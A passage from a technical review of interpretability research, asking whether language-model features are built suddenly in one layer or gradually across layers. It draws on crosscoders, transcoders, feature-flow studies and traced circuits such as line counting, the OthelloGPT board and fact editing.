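The shared entries are harder to interpret because an MLP that writes a feature already in the stream may be amplifying it, adding part of it or cancelling it. Lindsey and colleagues found that among entries with similar decoder lengths on both sides, the two directions had only a weak positive correlation on average. This suggests that MLPs also copy many features to a new direction without otherwise changing them, which would explain some of the drift.

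### How many layers does an entry depend on?

Decoder lengths may give a poor idea of which layers a crosscoder actually uses. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight neighbouring layers from the middle of each of four language models. They measured how widely each entry spread over the layers with a ratio they call coherence:

$$c = \frac{\sum_l v_l}{\max_l v_l}$$

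Coherence is 1 if $v_l$ is nonzero at only one layer and 8 if it is equal at all eight layers. For norm coherence, $v_l$ is the length of the entry's decoder vector at layer $l$. For functional coherence, $v_l$ is the average relative change in the entry's activation when the crosscoder receives zeros in place of layer $l$. Suppose that removing one layer changes the activation by 80 per cent, removing another by 40 per cent, and removing any one of four others by 10 per cent. Functional coherence is then 1.6/0.8 = 2.

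In the model Pythia-410M, an ordinary crosscoder writes a typical dictionary entry into nearly all eight layers (norm coherence averaged more than 7) but detects it from about two (functional coherence averaged about 2).

Neither number measures how many layers built the feature. A feature that was complete before the first of the eight layers can still be in the stream at all of them, which gives a norm coherence of 8. A feature that grew by an equal amount at each of the eight layers would have a norm coherence of only 4.5. An average above 7 therefore suggests that these features persist through the layers more than they grow within them. Demou and colleagues' crosscoders also limited the number of active entries but didn't penalise decoder length, so an entry could have long decoder vectors at every layer without being penalised for them.

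Functional coherence depends on which layers the crosscoder reads a feature from, and these may not be the layers that built it. For example, a feature that eight layers build together has a functional coherence of 1 if the encoder reads it only from the last of them. Functional coherence can also be 8 for a feature built in one layer, if the encoder reads it equally from eight later layers.

Demou and colleagues regard the low functional coherence as a defect and propose the fmxcoder to fix it. In an ordinary crosscoder, each layer has its own separate encoder and decoder matrices. The fmxcoder builds all of these matrices from a smaller set of shared parts (factorisation), so a training step that changes one layer's weights also changes the others'. During training, it also replaces each layer's input with zeros at random 5 per cent of the time (masking), but must still reconstruct all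 eight layers.

Across the four models, the fmxcoder reconstructed activations with 25 to 50 per cent less error than an ordinary crosscoder. It also had 3 to 13 times as many entries with a coherent meaning, as rated by a language model. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder had 405 such entries and the fmxcoder had 3,319. The fmxcoder's functional coherence was roughly double the crosscoder's. The entries with the highest functional coherence included one for US states and cities and one for verbs of advocacy, such as "lobbying" and "pleaded". Those with the lowest responded to digits, closing brackets or fragments of words.

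The lookup table that supplies a token's starting vector probably already marks which tokens are digits, so it's unlikely that any of the eight layers built the digit feature, although its functional coherence was 1.0. This is a reason to doubt that many layers build the meaningful features together while single layers build the superficial ones.

Masking also directly favours entries that read from many layers. If an entry reads a feature of strength 1 from one layer, masking removes the whole signal 5 per cent of the time, for an average squared error of 0.05. If it reads an eighth of the signal from each of eight layers, the average squared error is about 0.008. This advantage exists whenever the feature is present at all eight layers, even if a single earlier layer built it. The fmxcoder's high functional coherence is therefore biased evidence for gradual building. With factorisation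 but no masking, functional coherence stayed at about 2.

Masking also made the entries less useful for classification. Demou and colleagues tested how well the best single entry could sort texts by properties such as topic, language or sentiment. In Gemma 2 2B, the average score out of 100 was 51 for the ordinary crosscoder, 82 for factorisation alone and 73 for factorisation with masking. On these tasks, entries that depended on more layers were not better detectors.

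### One token or the average over many

A crosscoder gives each entry one activation per token and uses the same decoder lengths for every token, so its profiles are averages across tokens. Seeing what happens on a single token requires a dictionary with a separate activation at each layer.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on vectors from all the layers of a model, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. Each entry then stands for the same direction at every layer, so researchers can see at which layers it is active. Lawson and colleagues first joined all the layers' vectors into one long input, but abandoned that approach partly because it gave them no activations to plot layer by layer.

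They expected an entry to switch on at some layer and stay on, because what a layer writes stays in the residual stream. Instead, an entry was usually active at a single layer on any one token, though over 10 million tokens it was active at many different layers. In their main models, the variance of an entry's active layer within one token was only about 1 to 10 per cent of its total variance over all tokens. If the standard deviation over all tokens is 5 layers, the standard deviation within one token is about 0.5 to 1.6 layers.

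The average profile can therefore rise gradually even if the feature appears in a single layer on each token. Suppose a feature appears at full strength in layer 5 on a tenth of tokens, in layer 6 on another tenth, and so on up to layer 14. Its average strength rises by a tenth of full strength per layer, as it would if ten layers each wrote a tenth of the feature on every token. Such variation between tokens could account for some of the gradual profiles that Lindsey and colleagues found. It could easily arise in a transformer, since attention heads in different layers can copy the same feature to a token, depending on the sentence.

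A feature may persist, though, even if its dictionary entry is active at only one layer. Lawson and colleagues' main SAEs kept only the 32 strongest entries for each vector, so an entry could drop out because others were stronger, while its feature remained in the stream. A feature whose direction drifts may also activate a different entry at the next layer. To test for drift, the researchers first applied a correction trained to make each layer's activations more like those of the final layer. Entries were then active at somewhat more layers on a single token, but the general pattern remained. Entries were also active at more layers in larger models, whose neighbouring layers have more similar activations.

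### Following features from one layer to the next

Other researchers train a separate SAE for each layer and look for matching features. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 Small, comparing when features were active over 10 million tokens. They counted a feature as passed on if its activations correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of a feature in the next layer. A feature for panic passed this test at every step from layer 0 to layer 5. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80 per cent did in later layers.

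These figures probably overstate how many features layers build or remove, because the cut-off is strict and separately trained SAEs can divide the same activations into different entries, even at a single layer. When a feature seemed to disappear, Balcells and colleagues looked for it in the part of the next layer's activations that its SAE failed to reconstruct, but found no sign of it. They suggest that such features may have split or merged with others.

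Some new features looked like logical combinations of earlier ones. A layer 2 feature for Estonia resembled an AND, because it was almost never active unless two layer 1 features were active too, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. A layer 1 feature for the word "Life" resembled an OR, because it was almost always active when either of two layer 0 features for names containing "Life" was. Other features became more specialised. A layer 2 feature responded to "evidence" in legal, economic and scientific contexts, while a related layer 4 feature responded mainly to evidence in court.

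Sequential composition predicts this pattern, in which the final step happens in one layer. But the matches are correlations, which agreed only weakly with the effects of ablation. The Estonia example is also a less clear case than a true AND would be, because one of the inputs was already largely about Estonia, so layer 2 may only have made an existing feature more precise.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, tried to find out which part of a layer each feature came from. They compared the direction of an entry in the stream after a layer with the directions of entries at three possible sources: the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. If only the earlier stream had a close match, they inferred that the feature had passed through the layer. If only the MLP or attention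 output had one, they called the feature newborn. If the earlier stream and at least one of the two outputs had close matches, they called it processed, meaning that the layer had rewritten an existing feature.

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the origins of features were most uncertain up to about layer 5. The MLPs seemed to introduce new features in the middle layers, but after layer 18 they introduced fewer, and more features passed through from earlier layers. So the last third of the model may do relatively little to build features.

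Laptev and colleagues tested the matches by removing the likely source and checking whether the feature went away. Removing the best match worked much better than removing one picked at random from the five best. Removing a match weakened a feature less when the feature also had active matches elsewhere. We would expect this if a layer adds to a feature that is already present. But it doesn't show whether the layer amplified the feature or computed its own share, since both require the earlier stream to contain something along the same direction.

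They also tried to stop the model from writing about theoretical physics by weakening features related to the topic. This worked better at several layers than at a single layer. One explanation is that later layers write the features again after an intervention weakens them, though a broad topic probably also involves different features at different layers.

Comparing feature directions misses many of the causal links between layers. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which a feature in the stream and a feature in the next MLP's output together predicted a third feature after that MLP. They removed the MLP's feature and counted the link as strong if the third feature changed by at least two standard deviations. They found 38,125 strong links between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M. In 88 per cent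 of them, the third feature had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with both of the other two, so a search for close matches would have missed the link.

Features can combine to produce a new one that doesn't closely resemble any of them. For example, an equal mixture of three directions at right angles has a cosine of only 0.58 with each. A feature that seems new when measured with an SAE may therefore have been partly present in the stream already, as part of other features. When Droste and colleagues removed features from the stream, the matching MLP feature was strongly affected in 92 per cent of the 4,096 pairs they tested. Many of the features the MLP wrote thus depended on a particular feature already in the stream.

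The finding was weaker in a larger model, Gemma 3 4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 most promising combinations. About 54 per cent of the strong links there had both cosines below 0.7. Close matches are still informative. In Pythia-160M, 70 per cent of the combinations in which the MLP's feature closely matched the result were strong links.

### Half-built features in the SAE's error

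An SAE can also make a gradual process look sudden. Many SAEs, including the ones Laptev and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B, set an entry's activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. If a feature grows by 0.1 per layer and the threshold is 0.45 at every layer, the entry's activation would be zero for the first four layers and 0.5 at the fifth. The feature's values of 0.1 to 0.4 in the first four layers would be part of the SAEs' error, the difference between the real activations and the reconstruction.

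Some researchers have suggested that SAE errors contain half-built features of this kind. They examined how Gemma 2 2B chooses a verb after text such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls". When they replaced the errors at the last token with average values in all but the final two layers, performance fell to 0.13, on a scale where the intact model scores 1. An important feature for a plural subject appears at layer 18. If the errors mattered only because they contained an unfinished version of this feature, restoring the finished one should have reversed this drop.

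It had almost no effect, but restoring the 25 most important features at layer 18 raised the score to about 0.6, and restoring the same number at both layer 18 and layer 19 raised it to about 0.8. The errors in earlier layers could therefore contain unfinished versions of many features. They could also contain complete features that the SAEs missed and that later layers use as inputs, which would be sequential composition. This second explanation is at least as plausible, because SAEs can miss most of the features in artificial tests.

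### Reading from one layer and writing to many

A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it describes what the MLP does as well as which features are present. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder. Each entry reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $f^{k}$ is the list of activations for the entries that read from layer $k$, the predicted output of the MLP at layer $l$ is

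$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W^{k \to l}_{\text{dec}}\, f^{k}$$

This design assumes that what an entry reads at one layer determines everything it writes later. That assumption fits parallel splitting well, but an entry can also capture amplification, because a later layer's boost is predictable from the original feature. Both cases therefore appear as one entry that writes to several layers.

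Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some entries wrote mainly to one or a few layers, others wrote strongly through the last layer, and most fell in between. When they replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with the largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of a varied set of prompts.

The training penalty also biases how these writes spread across layers, because it strongly favours using a single entry where several layers write related things. Each entry's penalty is proportional to $\tanh(c \lVert d_i \rVert f_i)$, which levels off as its input grows. Here $c$ is a constant, $f_i$ is the entry's activation and $d_i$ is all of its decoder vectors joined end to end. If an entry writes to one layer with $c \lVert d_i \rVert f_i = 1$, its tanh term is 0.76, and nine such entries add up to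 6.9. For one entry that writes equally strongly to nine layers, the term is only 0.995.

Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with ordinary ones, which read and write at the same layer, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The ordinary transcoders showed a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced them all with features in layer 1. The ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforced each other. The cross-layer version did not show this.

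The Copenhagen chain is fairly direct evidence of amplification, to the extent that the ordinary transcoders reflect the real mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that cross-layer transcoders have a different causal structure from the model and may be unfaithful to it where such chains exist. When they changed a feature, the predicted effects one layer later were similar to the real effects, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over the following layers.

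Even a transcoder for one layer can produce the right outputs by a different method from the network's, as Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows with a toy model that computes absolute values. Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent the number of steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in a toy network with a known logical structure, they can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step calculations.

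The sparsity penalty can favour an unfaithful transcoder, as a small example shows. Suppose that layer 1 computes C = A AND B, layer 2 computes D = C AND E, $c = 1$, and each write has strength 1. A faithful transcoder has an entry for C at layer 1 and an entry for D at layer 2. When A, B and E are all present, both entries are active and the penalty is 1.52. An unfaithful transcoder can instead have two entries at layer 1, one for "A, B and E" and one for "A and B without E". When A, B and E are all present, only the first is active. It writes C to layer 1's output and D to layer 2's, for a penalty of 0.89. When A and B are present without E, each transcoder has one active entry and a penalty of 0.76.

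The unfaithful transcoder reproduces both layers' outputs exactly, but it makes it look as if layer 1 had already computed D. If we erase C from the stream between the two layers, D disappears in the real network, because layer 2 computes D from C. The unfaithful transcoder still produces D at full strength.

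## What do traced circuits show about particular features?

A feature dictionary covers thousands of features at once but shows little about how a network computes any one of them. Researchers can learn more by tracing a circuit. They pick one feature, find the attention heads and neurons that write it, and change them to see what happens. The six examples below come from language models, models trained on the board game Othello, and an image network.

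### Counting the characters in a line

Some text, such as old emails and source code, has a fixed line width, and a line ends when the next word wouldn't fit. To predict these line breaks, a language model needs a count of the characters already in the current line, but it receives tokens with no lengths attached. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose rewrapped for the study at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

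The model's average activations for the 150 counts form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation along it. If the model stored all 150 counts along one direction instead, either the highest counts would need enormous activations or neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish. Replacing the activations in the six dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break. Ablating these dimensions made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

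Five attention heads in layer 0, the first layer, produce most of the character count. Each head attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. One head switches after about four tokens and then attends to up to eight recent tokens. A token averages about four characters, so this head writes an estimate of about 16 characters while it attends to the line break, and about 48 once the break is out of range. It also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Other heads switch at other distances.

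One head can't form the curve, because it only takes a weighted sum of its inputs and so its output can't curve much more than they do. Each layer 0 head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together. The five heads together account for 93 per cent of the variation in the true count.

Adding heads from layer 1, for eleven in all, raises the explained share to 97 per cent and cuts the unexplained share by more than half. The layer 1 heads read the token lengths again, as in parallel splitting, and also read the estimate from layer 0, as in amplification. But they make the estimate more accurate, while pure amplification would only make it stronger. The count is mostly complete after layer 0, and layers 1 to 3 refine it.

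The later steps are a clear example of sequential composition. About a third of the way through the model, other heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines to calculate how many characters remain. These heads also work in groups, because one head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Much later, another feature combines the remaining space with the length of the likely next word and becomes active if the word won't fit.

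By then, the remaining space and the word length lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a weighted sum and a cut-off can determine in most cases whether the line should break. As with the basketball player's two names, a probe could therefore predict the line break before any neuron had compared the two quantities.

### Do attention features extend over several layers?

The counting heads share one representation within a layer. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, looked for similar sharing within the layers of an 18-layer model. They trained a dictionary to predict a layer's output from its input, and let each entry use any mixture of the layer's heads. When they restricted each entry to one head, the dictionary usually needed two to four times as many active entries to reach the same accuracy. Sharing between heads in the same layer therefore seems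 to be common.

To study whether layers share attention representations, Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on value vectors, which contain the information an attention head would copy from each token. A single SAE for layers 4 and 10 needed only about half as many active entries as two separate SAEs with the same total error. They regard this as significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers, but call their results preliminary.

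The joint SAE result is weaker evidence that several layers build a feature together. A head computes its value vectors from the residual stream, so a feature present at both layers can appear in both sets of value vectors, even if a single earlier layer built it. The joint SAE needs only one entry for such a feature, while the separate SAEs need two, which would explain the saving of about half. The researchers also chose layers 4 and 10 because they contained the clearest induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it last time, and two layers that do similar work are more likely than most to share features.

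### "Greater than" in GPT-2 Small

Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small tends to continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this to neurons in the late MLPs of the 12-layer model. Several of these neurons work together to raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones. The model has to adjust the scores of about a hundred possible endings, and each neuron contributes part of the pattern, so the model doesn't seem to compute a single yes-or-no feature for "greater than".

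Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examined the same task with a cross-layer transcoder. The researchers used the prompt about 1711 to select the entries that most influenced the answer, then varied the starting year to see which endings each entry promoted. The most influential entry for the ending "18" reads from layer 8 and mainly promotes endings above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. Another promotes endings above about 15. A third is active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promotes endings from about 10 to 30. None of these computes "greater than" alone, but their sum approximates it for this prompt.

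Some influential entries have little to do with the comparison. One promotes even numbers after an odd starting year, and another favours small endings and so works against the right answer. The model may really work this way, combining many rough preferences into a good answer. The transcoder could also be partly responsible, because when it replaced the MLPs, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original only 59 per cent of the time. Goodfire also selected the entries from a single prompt, so some may matter little in general.

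Parallel splitting is the closest of the four cases, since several components seem to use the starting year and each adds its own part of the answer. The six entries Goodfire discusses under "greater than" read from layers 7 to 9 if it numbered the entries consecutively by layer, which would match the one layer it reports. But Goodfire added together what each entry writes to different layers, so the results don't show how much each layer contributed. It also didn't remove any entries to see whether later ones depended on them, so some later layers could be amplifying what earlier ones wrote.

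### The board in Othello models

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of random legal moves, without receiving the board state as input. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes can classify each square from the residual stream as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc there belongs to the player whose turn it is.

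They also showed that the model uses these directions. When they added a direction to the stream to change one square, the predicted moves changed to fit the new board, averaging 0.10 wrong or missing moves, compared with 2.7 without the change. But they added the direction at every layer, so this test doesn't show which layers matter.

The probes became more accurate from layer to layer. The second row of the table is for a probe that detects which squares the latest move flipped. Its F1 score combines the share of flips it finds with the share of its detections that are right.

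| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board squares read correctly (%) | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Flipped squares (F1, %) | 74.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.3 |

Each layer up to layer 6 removes between a third and just under half of the remaining errors in reading the board. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) likewise found almost no change over the last three layers. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained similar models on versions of Othello with different rules, and probes on later layers were also more accurate in those models.

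These averages combine a sudden process with a gradual one. Whether a square is empty depends only on whether its move appears in the list. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe for empty squares was right 76.8 per cent of the time before the first attention sublayer and 98.9 per cent immediately after it. The heads in that sublayer copy the earlier moves to the current position, and their output for a move points almost exactly opposite to the "empty" direction for that square. Some heads handle the player's own moves and others the opponent's, but they are all in the same layer. The network therefore builds this feature in a single layer, as long as the list of moves counts as the input.

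Working out who owns an occupied square is harder because a disc can change colour many times. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that the model seems to combine many local rules that are often but not always right. One rule in layers 0 and 1 applies when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", which is a mistake if B4 or C4 is "mine". Later layers usually correct the mistake, but the model then needs more layers to reach the right answer. The readings for individual squares often rise and fall from layer to layer, even though the average in the table improves smoothly.

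A 2025 post based on a bachelor's thesis, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, describes how attention contributes to these corrections. Most heads attend either to the player's own moves or to the opponent's, and they copy information about each square's colour from those earlier positions. The copying gives more weight to moves that flipped the square and less to distant moves. In one example, the model had the wrong colour for square D3 at move 19. The attention sublayer of layer 1 corrected it, using the record of a flip at move 16. The MLP in the same layer then correctly changed the colour again, because move 19 itself flipped D3. A simplified version of this copying process predicted the colours written by the attention layers with 82 per cent accuracy.

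The same project tested the theory that the MLPs flip discs using a separate rule for each kind of flip, with a few neurons carrying out each rule. The theory failed a test in which the experimenter kept only the neurons that matched the rules that applied at each move and set the rest to their average activations. The model's record of flipped squares was then no more accurate than with every neuron set to its average, except in later layers, where many neurons were kept. The computation may involve more neurons than these rules can identify, though the experimenter doesn't rule out a programming error.

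A reader's comment on Lin and colleagues' post gives a good reason why the model can't compute the whole board in one layer. To work out which discs a move flips, the model needs the board before that move, which depends on earlier flips. But a transformer layer can only read what earlier layers wrote at previous positions. If layer 5 completes the board at every move, it can't use the completed board from the previous move. A game has up to 60 moves and the model has only eight layers, so it can't update the board one move at a time. It has to work from unfinished boards at earlier positions and improve its estimate over several layers.

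The network therefore computes the ownership of a square in more than one way. Many rules contribute to the estimate for the same square, as in parallel splitting, but later layers also use earlier estimates and correct them. The ablation table for the simple AND example doesn't cover such corrections, because the first layer's result in that example was weak but never wrong.

### From the board to legal moves

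The next step, from the board to the legal moves, looks more like sequential composition. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained decision trees (short sequences of yes-or-no questions) to predict each neuron's activation from the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as a diagonal of the opponent's discs ending in one of the player's own. Neurons that follow such rules are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, after layers 0 to 4 have built most of the board.

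For each square, Singh and colleagues ablated the neurons for one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made a move there legal with positions where a different pattern did. The move's probability fell by 0.057 in the first group and by 0.031 in the second. It fell below a hundredth of its original value in 5.8 per cent of cases in the first group and 1.5 per cent in the second. The neurons matter for their own patterns, but the model usually kept much of its prediction without them, so other components must contribute.

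Lin and colleagues also found that the scores of legal moves rise gradually across layers, but that the last layer mostly lowers them. Ablating a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 percentage points on average, while ablating one in layer 7 raised it by 15 points. They suggest that the last layer evens out the probabilities, because the model learned from randomly chosen moves and every legal move should be equally likely.

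The two steps also overlap. From about halfway through a game, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one with a fully correct board. Later layers may use an incomplete board, or the model may have shortcuts for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves.

Even in one small model, some features of the game seem to depend on a few layers and others on most of them. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, used SAEs to look for squares whose discs can never be flipped again. Most of the entries that matched such squares were in the second to fourth of the eight layers, though the results varied between training runs and the entries may instead detect edges and corners. In a model trained on two versions of Othello, Chawla and colleagues found a small circuit in the middle layers that identifies which rules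 apply. By steering it, they could control which rules the model followed when the moves so far fitted both versions.

### Facts about a named subject

Beckmann's example of recall used one neuron in one layer, but much of the work on stored facts concerns several neighbouring layers. Meng and colleagues' ROME method changes a fact by editing a single MLP layer, and their later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the best layer to edit is the one where the fact is stored.

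ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory. When the subject produces the pattern of neuron activations $k$, the matrix returns the vector $Wk$. To make it return a new vector $v^*$ instead, ROME changes the matrix to

$$W' = W + (v^* - Wk)\,u^{T}, \qquad u \cdot k = 1$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. For another subject with activations $k'$, the output changes in proportion to $u \cdot k'$, so ROME uses statistics from a large body of text to choose a $u$ that has little effect on other subjects.

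Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of denoising, to choose which layer to edit. In an example from Hase and colleagues, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the starting vectors of "The Space Needle" reduces that probability to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from the original run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and measures how much of the probability returns. Hase and colleagues usually restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers together, so a result for layer 6 describes layers 4 to 8. Such a test can't distinguish one layer that stores the whole fact from five that each store a part.

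They applied tracing to 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already recalled correctly. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME could still change them. At layer 6, its usual choice, the edits achieved 99 per cent of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability, and more than 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Much of the 94.7 per cent probably comes from the last layer, since edits at the other layers worked almost equally well.

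We would expect this from a residual stream whether or not one layer stores the fact. Suppose five layers each write 0.2 along the "Seattle" direction. Editing any one of them to write −0.8 along "Seattle" and 1 along "Paris" would leave the stream with no "Seattle" and a full-strength "Paris", although the other four layers still write the old fact. A successful edit therefore shows that one layer can override a fact, but not that the layer stored it.

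Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, make the same point with a different kind of behaviour edit. They developed a way to find the best edit at a given location. In their example, the best edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence of where a behaviour is encoded.

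More recent results are mixed. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that most facts share the same best layer for editing, which fits Hase and colleagues' view that the choice of layer matters more than where tracing locates the individual fact. But *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at layers and words with larger tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in blanks. Across layers, the correlation between tracing and editing results was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other.

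These results may not contradict Hase and colleagues, who compared tracing with editing fact by fact, while the newer studies seem to compare averages over many facts. Tracing could identify a generally useful region of the network and still be a poor guide for a particular fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded.

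I think this evidence probably shows several neighboring layers each doing part of the work in parallel, but it is weaker than the evidence for the line count or the Othello board. That interpretation would also fit Shone and Dunlap's finding that recalled facts usually depend on many neurons. To be more certain, researchers would need to ablate the layers one at a time and in pairs.

### Massive activations

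Some features appear in a single layer. In 2024, Sun and colleagues described massive activations, a few entries in a language model's residual stream that abruptly become far larger than the rest at one early layer.

A common later explanation connects these unusually large activations with attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend to something. It often attends to a token such as the first one, which serves as a sink. The counting heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku use the previous line break in a similar way. A very large activation could make a sink easy for the heads to distinguish from other tokens.

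OthelloGPT has a sink at its first position. Cao and colleagues found that the residual stream after layer 5 had a length of about 300 there, compared with about 23 at every other position. After normalisation, a write of a given size would therefore have only about a thirteenth of its usual effect at the first position. In a game of 59 moves, that position would also account for about three quarters of the total squared length of all the activations. A layer profile averaged over tokens could therefore mostly describe the sink, which is why Cao and colleagues left it out when they measured how activations change from move to move.

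The sudden rise fits both single-layer construction and sequential composition. A massive activation represents very little about the text, and at the first position it may indicate only that no token came before. Since the first token can't attend to later ones, its layers have no information to gather from other tokens, so there is less reason for building the activation to take many layers.

### Curves in an image network

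In 2020 and 2021, Cammarata and colleagues traced curve detectors in the vision model InceptionV1. These neurons respond to curved edges facing in particular directions, and they combine the outputs of neurons in earlier layers that detect lines and simpler curves. Gurnee and colleagues point out that curve detectors resemble the line-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because each detector or feature responds to a limited range of a continuous quantity.

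A detector that combines several short lines into a curve is an example of sequential composition. If it also takes simpler curves as input, it is harder to classify, because an earlier layer has already computed a rough version of the same feature. A probe for curves would probably improve gradually over these layers, even though each layer computes something new from the previous layer's output.

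Splitting a feature's computation in parallel across layers is also harder here than in a transformer, because there is no residual stream to carry forward the original inputs and the parts already computed.

### What separates sudden features from gradual ones

A feature seems more likely to appear suddenly when one layer can compute it exactly from information already available. For example, a single attention sublayer can find almost all the empty squares on an Othello board because it only has to check which squares have been played, so later layers have very little to correct.

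The line count and the ownership of Othello squares are built gradually because the first results are only estimates. A counting head has a limited range and uses an average token length, so combining it with other heads and a second layer reduces the error. An Othello model needs information about earlier boards that is itself unfinished. "Greater than" and factual recall may instead be gradual because many components can each push the output partly in the right direction without depending on the others.

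The gradual examples also combine more features. The line count has 150 possible values, "greater than" concerns about a hundred possible endings, and the Othello results average over many squares and moves. Combining features, like averaging over tokens, can make a series of sudden steps look gradual. But this can't explain all the gradual change, since Lin and colleagues saw the readings for single Othello squares change repeatedly across layers, and the layer 1 counting heads use the estimate from layer 0.

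### Which features researchers manage to trace

These examples aren't a random sample. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that a model does consistently well, because those are more likely to have clear mechanisms. Even so, they at first made little progress using only probes and patching, until they learned what to look for from a feature dictionary. Goodfire chose by hand which transcoder entries to describe. Singh and colleagues' short rules fit fewer than half of the neurons in layer 5 of OthelloGPT well. Failed attempts, like the theory about flipping discs, are probably published less often than successful ones.

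Case studies favour features with compact circuits, since researchers can test five attention heads much more easily than five hundred neurons in twenty layers. If many of the traced features still need several layers, the untraced ones may be spread even more widely. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a feature that one neuron computes in one step doesn't need a long investigation and may never get its own paper. Case studies can therefore show that both sudden and gradual features exist, but not how common each kind is.

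## Do whole networks improve steadily from layer to layer or in jumps?

Measurements of whole networks avoid the selection problem of case studies because they cover everything a layer does. But they usually average over many features, which can hide how each one develops. Suppose a 20-layer network builds 100 features, each in a single layer, and every layer builds five of them. The features' average strength rises by 5 per cent of its final value in each layer, although no feature is ever partly built. The average would be the same if every feature instead gained 5 per cent of its final strength in each layer.

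The two networks differ in how widely feature strengths spread around the average. After layer 10, the network that completes five features per layer has 50 features at full strength and 50 at zero, while the other has all 100 at half strength. Studies of whole networks rarely report this spread.

A jump in the average is more informative. If the average strength rises from 10 to 90 per cent in one layer, at least 60 of the 100 features must have gained more than half their strength there. However, this holds only if the measurement is proportional to strength, and many measurements are not.

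### Steady progress

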